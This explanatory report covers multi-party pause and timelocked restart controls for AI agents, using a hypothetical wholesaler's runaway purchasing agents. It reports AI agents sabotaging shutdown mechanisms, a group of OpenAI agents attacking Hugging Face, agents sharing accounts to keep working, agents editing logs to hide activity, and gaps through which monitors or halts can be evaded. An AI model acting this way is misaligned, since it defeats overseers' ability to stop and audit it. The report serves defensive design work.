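# Multi-party pause and delayed restart as emergency controls for AI agents

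## What a multi-party pause with a delayed restart is

A multi-party pause with a delayed restart is an emergency control for AI agents. Several people or bodies share the power to halt the agents, the halt order travels through a channel the agents cannot access, and restarting them requires wider agreement and a fixed wait. Its parts have precedents in the handling of nuclear weapons and in blockchain software. Its designer has to weigh the risk of letting a dangerous system run against the risk of stopping a sound one.

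### AI agents and the difficulty of stopping them

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and other programs (Homeland Security News Wire, *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*). The agent's tools are the programs and services it can use, and its credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give it access to them. The model by itself only produces output. If it writes a request to send an email, the email isn't sent until the program that holds the email account carries out the request. The law professor Oren Perez therefore concludes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that an engineer can halt the agent, whatever the model produces, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

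Halting an agent is difficult because someone has to do it in several places. One company may run the model, another the harness, and a bank or supplier the accounts. A halt in one place can leave activity running in another, and Perez finds that often no single party can stop the whole system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* likewise reports that strong AI systems run across many computers, with no single point from which to shut them down. Some effects also continue after the halt. For example, Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* notes that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment if the agent has already sent the instruction to another system.

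Unlike ordinary machines, agents can also work against the stop itself. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those set-ups were artificial, and the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16% in a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, so the higher figure is a poor guide to how often the problem arises in daily use. In July 2026, during internal security tests at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their own message board, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Homeland Security News Wire concludes that an organisation should test whether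 its agents stop as a group, since tests of single agents can miss what they do together.

### Quorum, timelock and out-of-band channel

A pause is an order that halts some or all of an agent system's activity and that someone can later lift. Its scope is how much it halts, from one tool or agent up to all of a provider's systems. A restart lifts the pause, in full or in stages.

A keyholder is a person or body whose approval counts towards a pause or a restart. The quorum is the number of approvals an order needs before it takes effect. It is written k-of-n, so under a 2-of-5 rule any two of the five keyholders are enough. A timelock is a delay that the system itself enforces between the approval of an action, here the restart, and the moment it takes effect. The veto window is the part of that delay during which a named party can still cancel a restart that the keyholders have approved.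 An out-of-band channel is a way to communicate that shares no accounts, networks or machines with the agents it is used to stop, so agents that have taken over the firm's email or chat cannot read, block or forge orders sent over it.

A hypothetical wholesaler has 300 purchasing agents, each of which watches stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, places orders and releases payments from the firm's accounts. A runaway failure, in which the agents keep buying goods that nobody needs, costs the firm $2 million an hour, or about $33,000 a minute. While the agents are paused, staff buy by hand and some deliveries run late, at an assumed cost of $50,000 an hour. Any two of the firm's five keyholders can order a pause, four must agree to a restart, and the timelock lasts 24 hours. These settings are placeholders, each of which a designer would have to justify. A pause might then run as follows.

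| Time | Event | Loss from the failure so far |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Faulty price data sets off runaway ordering | $0 |
| 02:10 | A monitor outside the agents' network rings all five keyholders on separate phones | $333,000 |
| 02:22 | A second keyholder approves the pause, which completes the quorum | $733,000 |
| 02:23 | The payment service and the model provider begin to refuse the agents' requests | $767,000 |
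| 16:00 | Engineers have corrected the data; a fourth keyholder approves the restart and the timelock begins | $767,000 |
| 16:00 next day | The timelock ends without a veto and the first agents resume work | $767,000 |

The agents are idle for more than 37 hours, which costs about $1.9 million at the assumed rate. One more hour of the failure would have cost slightly more than that. Orders that reached suppliers before 02:23 remain in effect, and staff have to cancel them separately.

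### Missed pauses and wrongful pauses

A missed pause occurs when a dangerous system keeps running because nobody paused it or nobody could in time. A wrongful pause occurs when someone halts a safe system by mistake, out of malice or under coercion. Perez illustrates both with an escalator's stop button. In February 2026, an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, caught a man's clothing and tightened it around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. But a rider who presses the button without cause can injure people standing on the steps.

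Missed pauses appear to be common with AI. Perez had two language models code 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Incident databases leave out harms that someone averted early, so the true share may well be lower. Wrongful pauses are harder to count because the parties tend to disagree about whether a pause was justified. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Global access to the public model returned only on July 1. Anthropic maintained that the weakness that prompted the order was narrow and already known. In a clearer case of a wrongful pause, which Perez also describes, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

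The usual response to the two errors is an asymmetry: a low bar for pausing and a high bar for restarting. Keyholders who receive an alarm do not yet know whether it is real, and a pause gives them time to find out. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, D the damage that a real failure would do if nobody paused, and H the cost of a needless halt. If the failure is real the firm has to halt sooner or later anyway, so H counts only against false alarms. Pausing is the cheaper choice when pD is greater than (1 − p)H, which gives the threshold

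p > H / (H + D).

Suppose that ignoring a real alarm would let the purchasing agents run uncontrolled for five more hours, so that D is $10 million. If the firm could lift a needless halt after one hour, H would be $50,000, and the keyholders should pause whenever they think the alarm has more than a 0.5% chance of being real. With a 24-hour timelock on every restart, H is at least $1.2 million and the threshold rises to about 11%. The timelock protects the restart, but the longer it is, the more expensive a needless pause becomes and the more keyholders may hesitate to order one.

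The asymmetry also holds only if a needless halt costs less than restarting a system that is still dangerous. The wholesaler meets this condition, since an hour of idle agents costs a fortieth as much as an hour of renewed failure. An agent that balances supply and demand on a power grid, or controls drug pumps in a hospital, may not. If halting such an agent cost $4 million an hour and its failure $2 million, then over equal periods the keyholders would need to be two-thirds sure of the danger before they paused, and a compulsory day's wait after a false alarm could do more harm than the fault they feared. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it.

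Process plants have long faced the problem that a shutdown can itself cause harm. A reactor keeps heat and pressure under control only while it runs properly, and Perez notes that cutting its power at the wrong moment can cause the release that operators want to prevent. They therefore shut it down in a set order and bring it to a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm and people can inspect it. The equivalent for a grid or hospital agent is to hand control to human operators or a simpler controller before the halt, with a restart rule that permits a quick return.

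### The two-person rule and blockchain pause functions

An earlier form of the quorum is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. In a Minuteman missile silo, two officers check a launch order against a sealed code, which they keep in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock. They must then turn their launch keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control centre must do the same, so no officer can launch alone, whether by accident or malice.

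The two-person rule guards against unauthorised action but not against inaction. If one officer refuses to turn a key, that crew cannot launch, which is the safer outcome for a weapon. If a firm applied the same rule to pausing its AI agents, one sleeping or unwilling keyholder could leave a runaway agent running. The rule suits the restart much better, because a refusal there leaves the agents halted. The nuclear record also suggests that people may defeat a lock if they fear it will block an action they think urgent. The nuclear safety expert Bruce Blair said that US Strategic Air Command feared the Minuteman codes would be unavailable in a crisis and set them all to eight zeros. The Air Force told a congressional committee that no such code had ever enabled a Minuteman missile, which leaves open whether the locks were set to eight zeros.

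Blockchains are the closest software model. A blockchain is a record that many computers share without a central operator. A smart contract is a program on that record that holds money and moves it by rules written in advance. Every computer in the network applies those rules in the same way. Because there is no central operator to reverse a theft, many developers add a pause function, an instruction that makes the program refuse some or all operations until someone with authority lifts the pause. That authority often belongs to a multi-signature wallet, an account that acts only when a set number of keyholders have each signed with their own secret key.

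Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, sort these emergency powers by how much they halt and who can trigger them (a fixed set of signers, an appointed council or a general vote). They describe the tradeoff using two terms from computer science: safety, which means that bad changes such as theft do not happen, and liveness, which means that legitimate work eventually gets done. A pause gives up some liveness for safety. Failing to pause when needed therefore reduces safety, while pausing wrongly reduces liveness without improving safety.

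Approval counts and restart delays are easy to apply to AI agents, since any program can check signatures and block a restart until a set time. Making a pause take effect everywhere is harder. When a smart contract pauses, every computer in the network treats it as paused, but the wholesaler's 300 agents depend on a model provider, a bank and dozens of suppliers, each with its own pause control.

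### What AI developers have published

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for stopping its research systems. The service halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identity number and attaches it to every request for model output. The engine that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring system marks the job as stopped, the engine rejects its requests. If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests, according to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). OpenAI has not published an independent test of the system or the number of stops caused by false alarms, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*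 points out.

Deciding to pause takes far longer than carrying out the pause. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports an OpenAI rule that responders to a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule applies the asymmetry by making a pause the default when responders are in doubt. At the wholesaler's rate of loss, those 30 minutes would cost $1 million, and Control Room's 35 seconds would cost about $19,000.

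OpenAI's restarts depend on evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, the company assessed each paused workload before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development, and that an internal advisory group may review the decision and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. This process can involve more than one body, but the company does not describe a vote of keyholders or give a fixed waiting time.

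Commercial products give fewer parties the power to stop an agent. An authorised administrator triggers CrowdStrike's switch, according to DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch*, and an operator triggers the one from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which Axios describes as able to halt anything from a single request to a whole company account. JetStream Security says in Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) that its switch is reversible and stops one agent while leaving the rest running. None of these descriptions mentions a quorum or a timelock. These components do exist in ordinary computing. For example, Amazon Web Services lets customers require a set number of approvers before a protected operation goes ahead.

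No news coverage up to November 2026 describes an AI developer that combines a quorum of keyholders with a timelocked restart, though a company could have such a rule without publishing it. On October 4, Perez wrote that no leading developer's safety framework provided for halting a model already running. Control Room has since narrowed that gap for OpenAI's research systems by cutting off the model's output, but the research job's own code keeps running.

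## Decide what the pause must stop

Whoever orders a pause has to know how much it stops and where it is enforced. The wholesaler's keyholders paused all 300 purchasing agents, and the payment service and the model provider enforced the order. A narrower pause would have kept more of the business running, and a pause enforced at other points would have left different activity running. The designer should decide the scope and the enforcement points in advance, because a keyholder woken by an alarm at 02:10 has no time to work out which systems an agent can reach.

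### Levels of scope

At the wholesaler, a pause could cover any of the following, from the narrowest to the widest:

- one tool call, such as an order that an agent has requested but no supplier has received
- one agent, such as the one that buys packaging
- one session, meaning all the work on a single task, including any sub-agents (agents that the first agent starts to do parts of the task)
- one class of work, such as every payment or every order above $10,000, whichever agent makes it
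- the wholesaler's whole account with its model provider, including agents that have nothing to do with purchasing
- one model, for every customer who uses it

The middle levels overlap, because a session can involve several agents and a class of work can cut across all of them.

MuleSoft's kill switch can stop a single request, a session, one running copy of an agent, or a whole company account. The company advises customers to match the setting to the incident, so that they don't take a dozen healthy agents offline to stop a faulty one. These claims come from the company's own announcement, which gives no test results.

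A narrow pause works only if the fault is confined to the paused agents. Suppose an alarm points to one purchasing agent, and engineers need an hour to find out whether the other 299 have the same fault. If the keyholders pause only the first agent and the others are faulty, the firm loses almost $2 million in that hour. If they pause all 300 and the others are not faulty, the halt costs almost $50,000. By the formula H / (H + D), the wide pause is cheaper on average if the chance of a common fault is above about 2.4%. In the running example, every agent reads the same faulty price data, so pausing one of them would have prevented only a three-hundredth of the loss.

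If every restart had a 24-hour timelock, the needless halt would cost about $1.25 million and the threshold would rise to about 38%. A long wait after every pause, whatever its scope, therefore gives keyholders a reason to choose a narrow pause when they should choose a wide one.

Keyholders can also choose only scopes that the firm's systems can tell apart. Anthropic, for instance, could not bar foreign nationals from its models without barring other users too. If the wholesaler's 300 agents share one login at the bank, the bank can only refuse all of them or none. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent workload its own identity, so that the firm can revoke that workload's access. To halt one class of work across all its agents, the wholesaler would also need to label each request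 as a quote, an order or a payment.

### Where a halt takes effect

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on August 20, 2026, and plans to replace it with formal guidance. The advice is mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency wants these organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately and warns that this may take more than stopping the agent's own process. The agency recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and disconnect the agents from the infrastructure that runs their models.

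A purchasing agent depends on a model, a running program, credentials, a network connection and the services that receive its requests. The firm or its partners can halt the agent at any of these points, but each halt leaves something running.

Cutting off model inference, the computation that produces the model's output, prevents the agent from making new decisions. OpenAI's Control Room works at this point. But the harness is ordinary software, so it can keep sending queued orders, retrying failed requests or running a script the agent wrote earlier. It may also switch to another model if the firm has arranged a backup provider. MuleSoft claims to prevent this switch by simultaneously blocking a halted agent at all its model proxies, the programs that pass requests between the agent and the model. This would not stop an agent that can reach a model without using one of those proxies.

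Terminating the agent's process, the program that runs the harness, stops the queue and the retries on that machine. It does not stop scripts or sub-agents on other machines, and many servers automatically restart crashed programs. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the security company CrowdStrike says its kill switch terminates an agent where it runs, prevents it from launching again and cuts its access to the company network. In the same article, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, objects that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time.

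An attempt to terminate an agent can also fail. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026) is a draft specification for software that confines and stops agents. Its kill switch calls a termination function and by default waits five seconds for a response. If the function is missing, crashes or takes too long, the system records that it did not terminate the agent. It then removes the agent from the kill switch's register whether or not termination succeeded, so an operator may need another way to stop an agent that is still running. The draft also provides for quarantine, but Microsoft acknowledges that its reference version records a quarantine without enforcing it. The wholesaler should therefore confirm a halt from outside the system, for example by checking with the payment service that requests have stopped arriving.

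Revoking an agent's credentials takes away its access to accounts but leaves it running. According to Turner, the NCSC counts every key, access grant and open login session available to an agent as part of its "blast radius", the extent of the damage it could do. Revocation can take time to work because many services accept an access token until it expires, without checking whether the issuer has withdrawn it. If the wholesaler's tokens last 15 minutes, the agents could spend another $500,000 after the firm has revoked them. The NCSC recommends the shortest workable lifetime, which applies the idea of a lease to each credential. It also suggests keeping credentials in a proxy that adds them to the agent's requests, so that the agent never holds them and the firm can block its next request by changing the proxy.

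Cutting network access stops new orders from leaving, but the agent can still change or delete files on its own machine. How much else continues depends on the network design. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises four levels of network access in the NCSC's advice. The first allows unrestricted internet access, the second a list of approved destinations, the third only the model's own service, and the fourth no outside connection, with the model running next to the agent. The wholesaler's agents have to reach suppliers and a bank, so they need the second level, and an operator can halt their traffic by emptying the list. At the fourth level, staff would have to stop the process or the machine, because there is no outside connection to cut and no provider to refuse requests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes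 a platform sold by Nvidia that can quarantine an agent if it tries to leave its confined environment. The platform does this from separate hardware, so it does not depend on a machine that the agent may have taken over.

The last place to enforce a pause is the service that receives the agents' requests. The bank can refuse every payment from the agents' accounts, whichever machine or model requested it. But the agents keep running and can use any service that still accepts them. If the wholesaler had blocked only payments at 02:23, the agents would have kept ordering goods, and the firm would have owed money for them. The wholesaler also has to arrange the refusal separately with the bank and each of its dozens of suppliers.

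Every point leaves a gap, so a pause for a serious alarm should use several at once. The receiving services and the model provider are the most urgent, because together they stop new harm and new decisions. If the firm revoked only the credentials, the agent would still be running and could look for another way to finish its task.

### Sub-agents and shared accounts

A sub-agent usually runs as a separate process, sometimes on another machine, with its own connection to the model. Once it has its instructions, it may not need its parent again until it reports a result. Suppose a purchasing agent starts ten sub-agents, each with authority to negotiate with one supplier and place an order. If an operator then terminates the parent, the sub-agents can still place ten orders, and the operator may have removed the only program that could have sent them a stop signal.

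To halt the whole group, the firm needs a record that links every sub-agent to its parent and its session. Microsoft requires developers to register a child agent when a parent delegates work to it, and does not allow the child more privileges than the parent. Its kill switch rules cover one agent in one session and do not mention children, so a developer would have to add a step to halt them. The pause should begin by blocking the creation of new sub-agents, because an agent may otherwise start them faster than staff can find them.

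Under the same draft, the kill switch should try to pass an agent's unfinished steps to a substitute before terminating it. This makes sense when one agent has crashed and the rest are sound, but during the wholesaler's runaway ordering, the substitute would read the same faulty prices and complete the bad orders. The firm should therefore switch off automatic handover during a pause, unless the work goes to a person or to a simpler program that does not share the fault.

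Agents without a common parent can also continue each other's work. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found agents sharing accounts and files with others that had the same goal. Some considered creating new accounts to keep going. These tests show why revoking one agent's credentials may not be enough. The institute had disabled safeguards against misuse and given the agents open internet access, so how often this happens in ordinary use is still unknown from the tests. If the wholesaler's agents can use each other's accounts, the wholesaler has to halt the group and revoke every credential that any member could reach.

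### Payments and orders already sent

A payment instruction can still go through after the agent is paused, because the bank's own systems carry it out. Gulf News points out that staff have to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. The same applies to an order that a supplier has begun to pack. Heaton adds that even a read-only agent can trigger actions, because fetching a web page may confirm a request or start a password reset.

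A designer can reduce this problem by putting a delay between the agent's decision and its effect. Suppose the wholesaler had held every outgoing order for ten minutes in a queue that the agents could not change, and that a pause froze the queue. When the pause took effect at 02:23, the orders from 02:13 onwards would still have been in the queue, and the loss would have been about $433,000 instead of $767,000. A 30-minute hold would have caught every bad order, but it would also have delayed the good ones by half an hour. That delay matters little for restocking a warehouse, but it would make an agent that balances a power grid useless.

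Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. In Microsoft's draft, the developer records for each action whether it is fully, partly or not at all reversible, how to undo it, and how long that remains possible, with a maximum of 24 hours. The pause in the running example lasts more than 37 hours. An order that the wholesaler could cancel at 02:23 may be final before the agents resume work, so staff have to cancel bad orders during the pause to avoid losing the firm money.

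### A safe state for the purchasing agents

The wholesaler's agents are in a safe state when four conditions hold. No agent, sub-agent or script can send a new order or payment. Staff have a complete list of unfinished transactions and know which they can still cancel. Records of what the agents did are stored where the agents cannot alter them. Staff can buy urgent stock by hand.

Half-finished transactions need the most work. An agent may have booked a delivery and confirmed an order but not yet paid the supplier. If staff do nothing, the goods will arrive and the supplier will expect payment. If they cancel everything, they also lose sound orders that were open at 02:00. Microsoft's draft includes an automatic method called a saga, which undoes the completed steps in reverse order when a step fails. For this purchase, it would cancel the order and then the delivery. But undoing transactions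 means sending instructions to suppliers. If the program that does this uses the agents' credentials, the pause will block it. If the pause exempts those credentials, the agents may be able to use them too. A separate staff account that can only view and cancel transactions avoids both problems and lets a person decide which orders to keep.

Staff can make those decisions only if they trust the records. According to Turner, the NCSC advises organisations to keep agents' transcripts, access logs and network traffic, and to make the logs impossible to change where they can. In the AI Security Institute's tests, agents edited their earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone raised an alarm. One protection is a hash chain, which Microsoft and MuleSoft use. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so a later change to one entry breaks the chain from that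 point on. However, an intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the wholesaler should regularly copy the latest code to a system outside the agents' reach. Microsoft's draft permits such a copy but does not require it.

Investigators may also need the agent's working state, meaning its instructions, recent messages and the data it was using. Terminating the process can erase anything held only in memory, so if the other enforcement points are working, it is better to suspend the process and copy its state first. MuleSoft claims that a single command returns a halted agent to the exact state it was in before the halt. That would be convenient after a false alarm, but after a real one it could bring back the cause, such as the faulty prices or a malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's message. The firm should keep the old state as evidence and restart the agents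 from a corrected one.

### Where one organisation's reach ends

So far the wholesaler has mostly been stopping its own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none of them can control the whole. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

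The 300 purchasing agents on their own belong to the first tier, so the wholesaler can pause all of them without asking another agent's owner. It still needs the bank and the model provider to enforce the pause on their own systems, because the tiers describe who governs the agents, not who runs the services they use. Its contracts should state how quickly each provider will act on a pause order.

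If the wholesaler joins an online marketplace where suppliers' agents answer its requests, it moves to the second tier. It can halt its own agents but not a supplier's agent, which may already have passed the order to a manufacturer. The marketplace operator may be able to suspend both sides' agents. The members need to agree beforehand on when the operator may do so and what happens to open offers when one member pauses.

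In the third tier, the agents deal with unknown sellers on the open internet, and nobody can order all of them to stop. The wholesaler can halt its own agents, block incoming requests and warn the sellers it can identify. The NCSC recommends making it easy for outsiders to trace an agent's traffic to its owner, for example by using network addresses that others can look up. A seller who notices a flood of absurd orders could then contact the wholesaler, which can stop them.

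Only the provider can pause a whole model, and, as Gulf News notes, its control does not extend to versions that others operate independently. Most of the harm from such a pause would fall on customers whose agents were working properly. The wholesaler's fault came from its own price data, so pausing the whole model would have stopped far more agents than necessary.

The table lists the wholesaler's options, assuming it has built the outgoing queue and given each agent its own identity. When the cause of an alarm is unknown and all 300 agents could plausibly share a fault, the wholesaler should pause them all by default.

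| Scope | Enforcement point | What is lost | What still runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | Outgoing queue | One purchase, perhaps a sound one | All agents, including the one that made the order |
| One agent and its sub-agents | Process, credentials and model access | Automatic buying of one group of goods, about $170 an hour | The other agents, including any with the same fault; orders already sent |
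| All payments | Payment service | Suppliers' goodwill, as sound bills go unpaid | All agents, which can keep ordering goods that the firm must pay for |
| All orders and payments | Outgoing queue and payment service | Automatic buying, about $50,000 an hour | Agents' other work, such as asking for quotes and changing stock records |
| All 300 agents | Outgoing queue, payment service, model provider, credentials and processes | Automatic buying and the agents' other work, about $50,000 an hour | Payments that the bank has accepted; orders that suppliers have received; suppliers' own agents |
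| The wholesaler's account with the model provider | Model inference | Purchasing and every other service that uses the account | Queues and scripts that need no model; orders and payments already sent |
| The model, for all customers | Model inference, by the provider's decision | Every customer's services that depend on the model | Copies that others operate; customers' queues and scripts; actions already sent |

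## Choose who may pause and how many must agree

The wholesaler lets any two of its five keyholders order a pause, but the designer still has to choose the keyholders and justify requiring two of them to agree. Choosing the keyholders comes first, because changing the quorum does little good if they cannot recognise the danger, do not answer the phone or have a reason to keep the agents running.

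### Candidates for a key

An ideal keyholder would recognise a dangerous failure, respond within minutes, take no orders from the people who run the agents, and gain nothing from a missed or wrongful pause. The table compares six candidates by what can reasonably be expected of each role, though individual firms may differ.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
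| Operator on duty | Knows what a normal night's ordering looks like | A few minutes | Low: reports to the purchasing managers | May fear blame for late deliveries |
| Security lead | Recognises intrusions and stolen credentials, but knows less about purchasing | Minutes, if on call | Moderate: same employer, different department | Bears little of the cost of a needless pause, so may order one too readily |
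| Outside auditor | Knows the firm's controls, but not tonight's events | Hours, unless the firm pays for a duty desk | High, though the firm pays the fee | A missed pause hurts its reputation, a needless one may lose it the client |
| Customer or supplier | Sees the effects, such as absurd orders | Minutes to hours | High | May profit from the bad orders or from halting a rival |
| Regulator | Sees reports from many firms, but little of this one | Days | High | Faces public blame for either error |
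| Automatic monitor | Has only the data it measures | Seconds | Depends on whose machines it runs on | None, but a person with motives sets its thresholds |

The operator on duty knows the most and responds first, but reports to managers whose deliveries run late during a pause. Perez warns that the party that profits from continued operation may lack an incentive to interrupt it. A firm can reduce the pressure to keep running by promising not to punish anyone who pauses in good faith. It can also separate the right to recommend a stop from the right to order one. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown because of a hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order it.

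Outsiders may notice a failure before the firm does. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own systems. A supplier who receives the same order forty times may also notice the problem first. But a stop that anyone can use also attracts abuse. Perez reports that Greater Anglia, a British train operator, counted 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

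Railways let passengers raise an alarm without letting them choose where the train stops. On current carriages, the passenger alarm applies the brakes while the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. The wholesaler could likewise let a supplier's report alert the keyholders without counting towards the quorum. The wholesaler should also confirm to the supplier that someone has received the report. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

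A regulator is too slow to order a pause in the first hours of an emergency. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, the European regulator on March 12 and the US Federal Aviation Administration on March 13. Those were fast decisions for public bodies, but two days of runaway ordering would cost the wholesaler $96 million. A regulator is better placed to order a pause that the firm refuses, or to prolong one that the firm wants to end, provided it has the legal power.

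Suppose the wholesaler gives its five keys to the purchasing operator on duty, the security lead, the head of finance, an engineer at a branch in another time zone, and an audit firm with a paid night desk. The operator's key passes to whoever is on shift, so the person watching the orders always has it. The automatic monitor has no vote among these five, but it has a limited power of its own.

### Why a keyholder may not act

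Giving someone the right to pause does not ensure that they will use it. At Davis station in Somerville, where an escalator fatally injured a man in February 2026, any rider could have pressed the stop button. It was within reach, had the legally required marking, and took no training to use. About twelve people walked past before someone called 911 after roughly 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Perez, who puts the call at about twenty minutes, adds that two riders pulled at the man briefly and then moved on. So at least some people saw that he needed help and did not press the button.

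If each of the twelve riders had independently had a 20% chance of pressing it, the chance that at least one would have pressed it was 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. Either the individual chances were much lower, or the riders influenced one another, perhaps because each saw others walking on. One accident is not enough to tell which. The accident may also be unusual, since a study of security footage that Perez cites found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

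The same escalator caught another rider's clothing in July 2026. This time the person ahead pressed the emergency stop, and the rider escaped with a hand injury, as WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports. Perez says the stop came within about two minutes and followed a transit authority campaign to remind riders of the stop buttons. The campaign may have helped, but so may publicity about the first accident or the second rider's position right behind someone when they fell.

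Training and a clear duty don't solve the problem either. Pilots must abandon a landing and go around if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control room staff attributed several pressure alarms to a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The alarms were caused by a toxic release that killed four workers.

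The wholesaler can make a response more likely by making the alarm specific. The message "unusual agent activity" encourages holders to guess, as the La Porte staff did. They have less to interpret if the message includes the order volume (forty times normal), a recommendation to pause all 300 agents and a request for a yes or no within five minutes. The wholesaler should also name one holder who must answer first, so that nobody assumes another of the five has already dealt with the alarm. Because people may still hesitate, a machine should be able to order a short pause without them.

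### Automatic triggers

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes such triggers for agents that have different owners and work together through a blockchain. A program called the Guardian freezes an agent that makes more than 40 tool calls or exchanges more than 120 messages in one task, or that produces text too different from its earlier work. To measure the difference, an embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The Guardian compares the list with the average for the agent's last 20 tasks and treats a distance of more than two standard deviations as abnormal. The text alone can cause a freeze only if two embedding models from different companies both give an abnormal result.

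The freeze halts the agent at once and saves its memory for inspection. If the same agent triggers three freezes within 20 minutes, the whole job stops, including the other agents working on it. Only a panel of at least five people, preferably seven, can lift a freeze. This takes the asymmetry in the wholesaler's rule further, because a machine can pause the agents on its own but can't restart them.

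Ruan and Zhang accept a false alarm rate of about 2.28%, which is the share of a bell-shaped distribution more than two standard deviations above the average. They have not measured the real rate, and their paper reports no experimental results. If each of the wholesaler's 300 agents completed one task an hour, a single scorer with that rate would wrongly flag about seven tasks an hour. Two scorers with independent errors would both flag a normal task 0.05% of the time, or about once every six hours across the firm. But the two scorers read the same text, so their errors probably overlap, and the number of tasks both wrongly flag would lie between these figures. An idle agent costs the wholesaler about $170 an hour, so the firm could tolerate several needless freezes a day if somebody reviewed them promptly.

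The Guardian might well have missed the fault at the wholesaler. An agent that buys too much because of wrong prices may write much the same text as on any other night, and it may make few tool calls in each task while starting far too many tasks. The Guardian is also weak against slow changes, because it compares each task with an average that includes every earlier odd one. Perez describes an assistant that drifts from its assignment one reasonable step at a time, so no single step would justify stopping it. A limit on total spending per hour, measured at the payment service, would be a simpler control on runaway purchasing and harder for the agents to avoid.

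An automatic trigger also gives an attacker a way to cause a wrongful pause. Ruan and Zhang note that someone who provoked three odd but harmless actions over 19 minutes could stop an entire job. They would therefore allow agents with a good record up to six freezes before the full stop, and would not count freezes that the panel judges false. But an attacker who takes over a trusted agent also benefits from the higher limit. Ruan and Zhang would also double the counting period after each full stop, from 20 minutes to 40 and then 80. That seems to defeat its purpose, because a longer period includes more freezes and so makes the next full stop easier to provoke.

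Finally, a monitor's independence depends on the machines it runs on. In AgentCity, the program that carries out a freeze runs in the same environment as the programs it is supposed to halt. Ruan and Zhang concede that an attacker who controls that environment could suppress the halt during gaps of up to about six seconds, before the blockchain record catches up. The wholesaler's monitor avoids this weakness by running outside the agents' network. If the monitor uses a language model, that model should come from a different provider than the agents' models, so that one corrupted model cannot affect both the agents and the monitor.

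### Voting among monitors

Process plants also rely on automatic triggers. Perez describes a typical system, in which sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. If the system has more than one sensor, its designer must decide how many have to signal danger before the plant shuts down. This number is a quorum, and the arithmetic for choosing it is simpler than for a quorum of people.

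Suppose that each sensor misses 1% of real dangers and falsely flags 5% of harmless disturbances, and that these errors are independent across sensors. Four rules would then give the following results.

| Rule | Real dangers missed | Harmless disturbances that cause a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 5% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two of two | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.73% |

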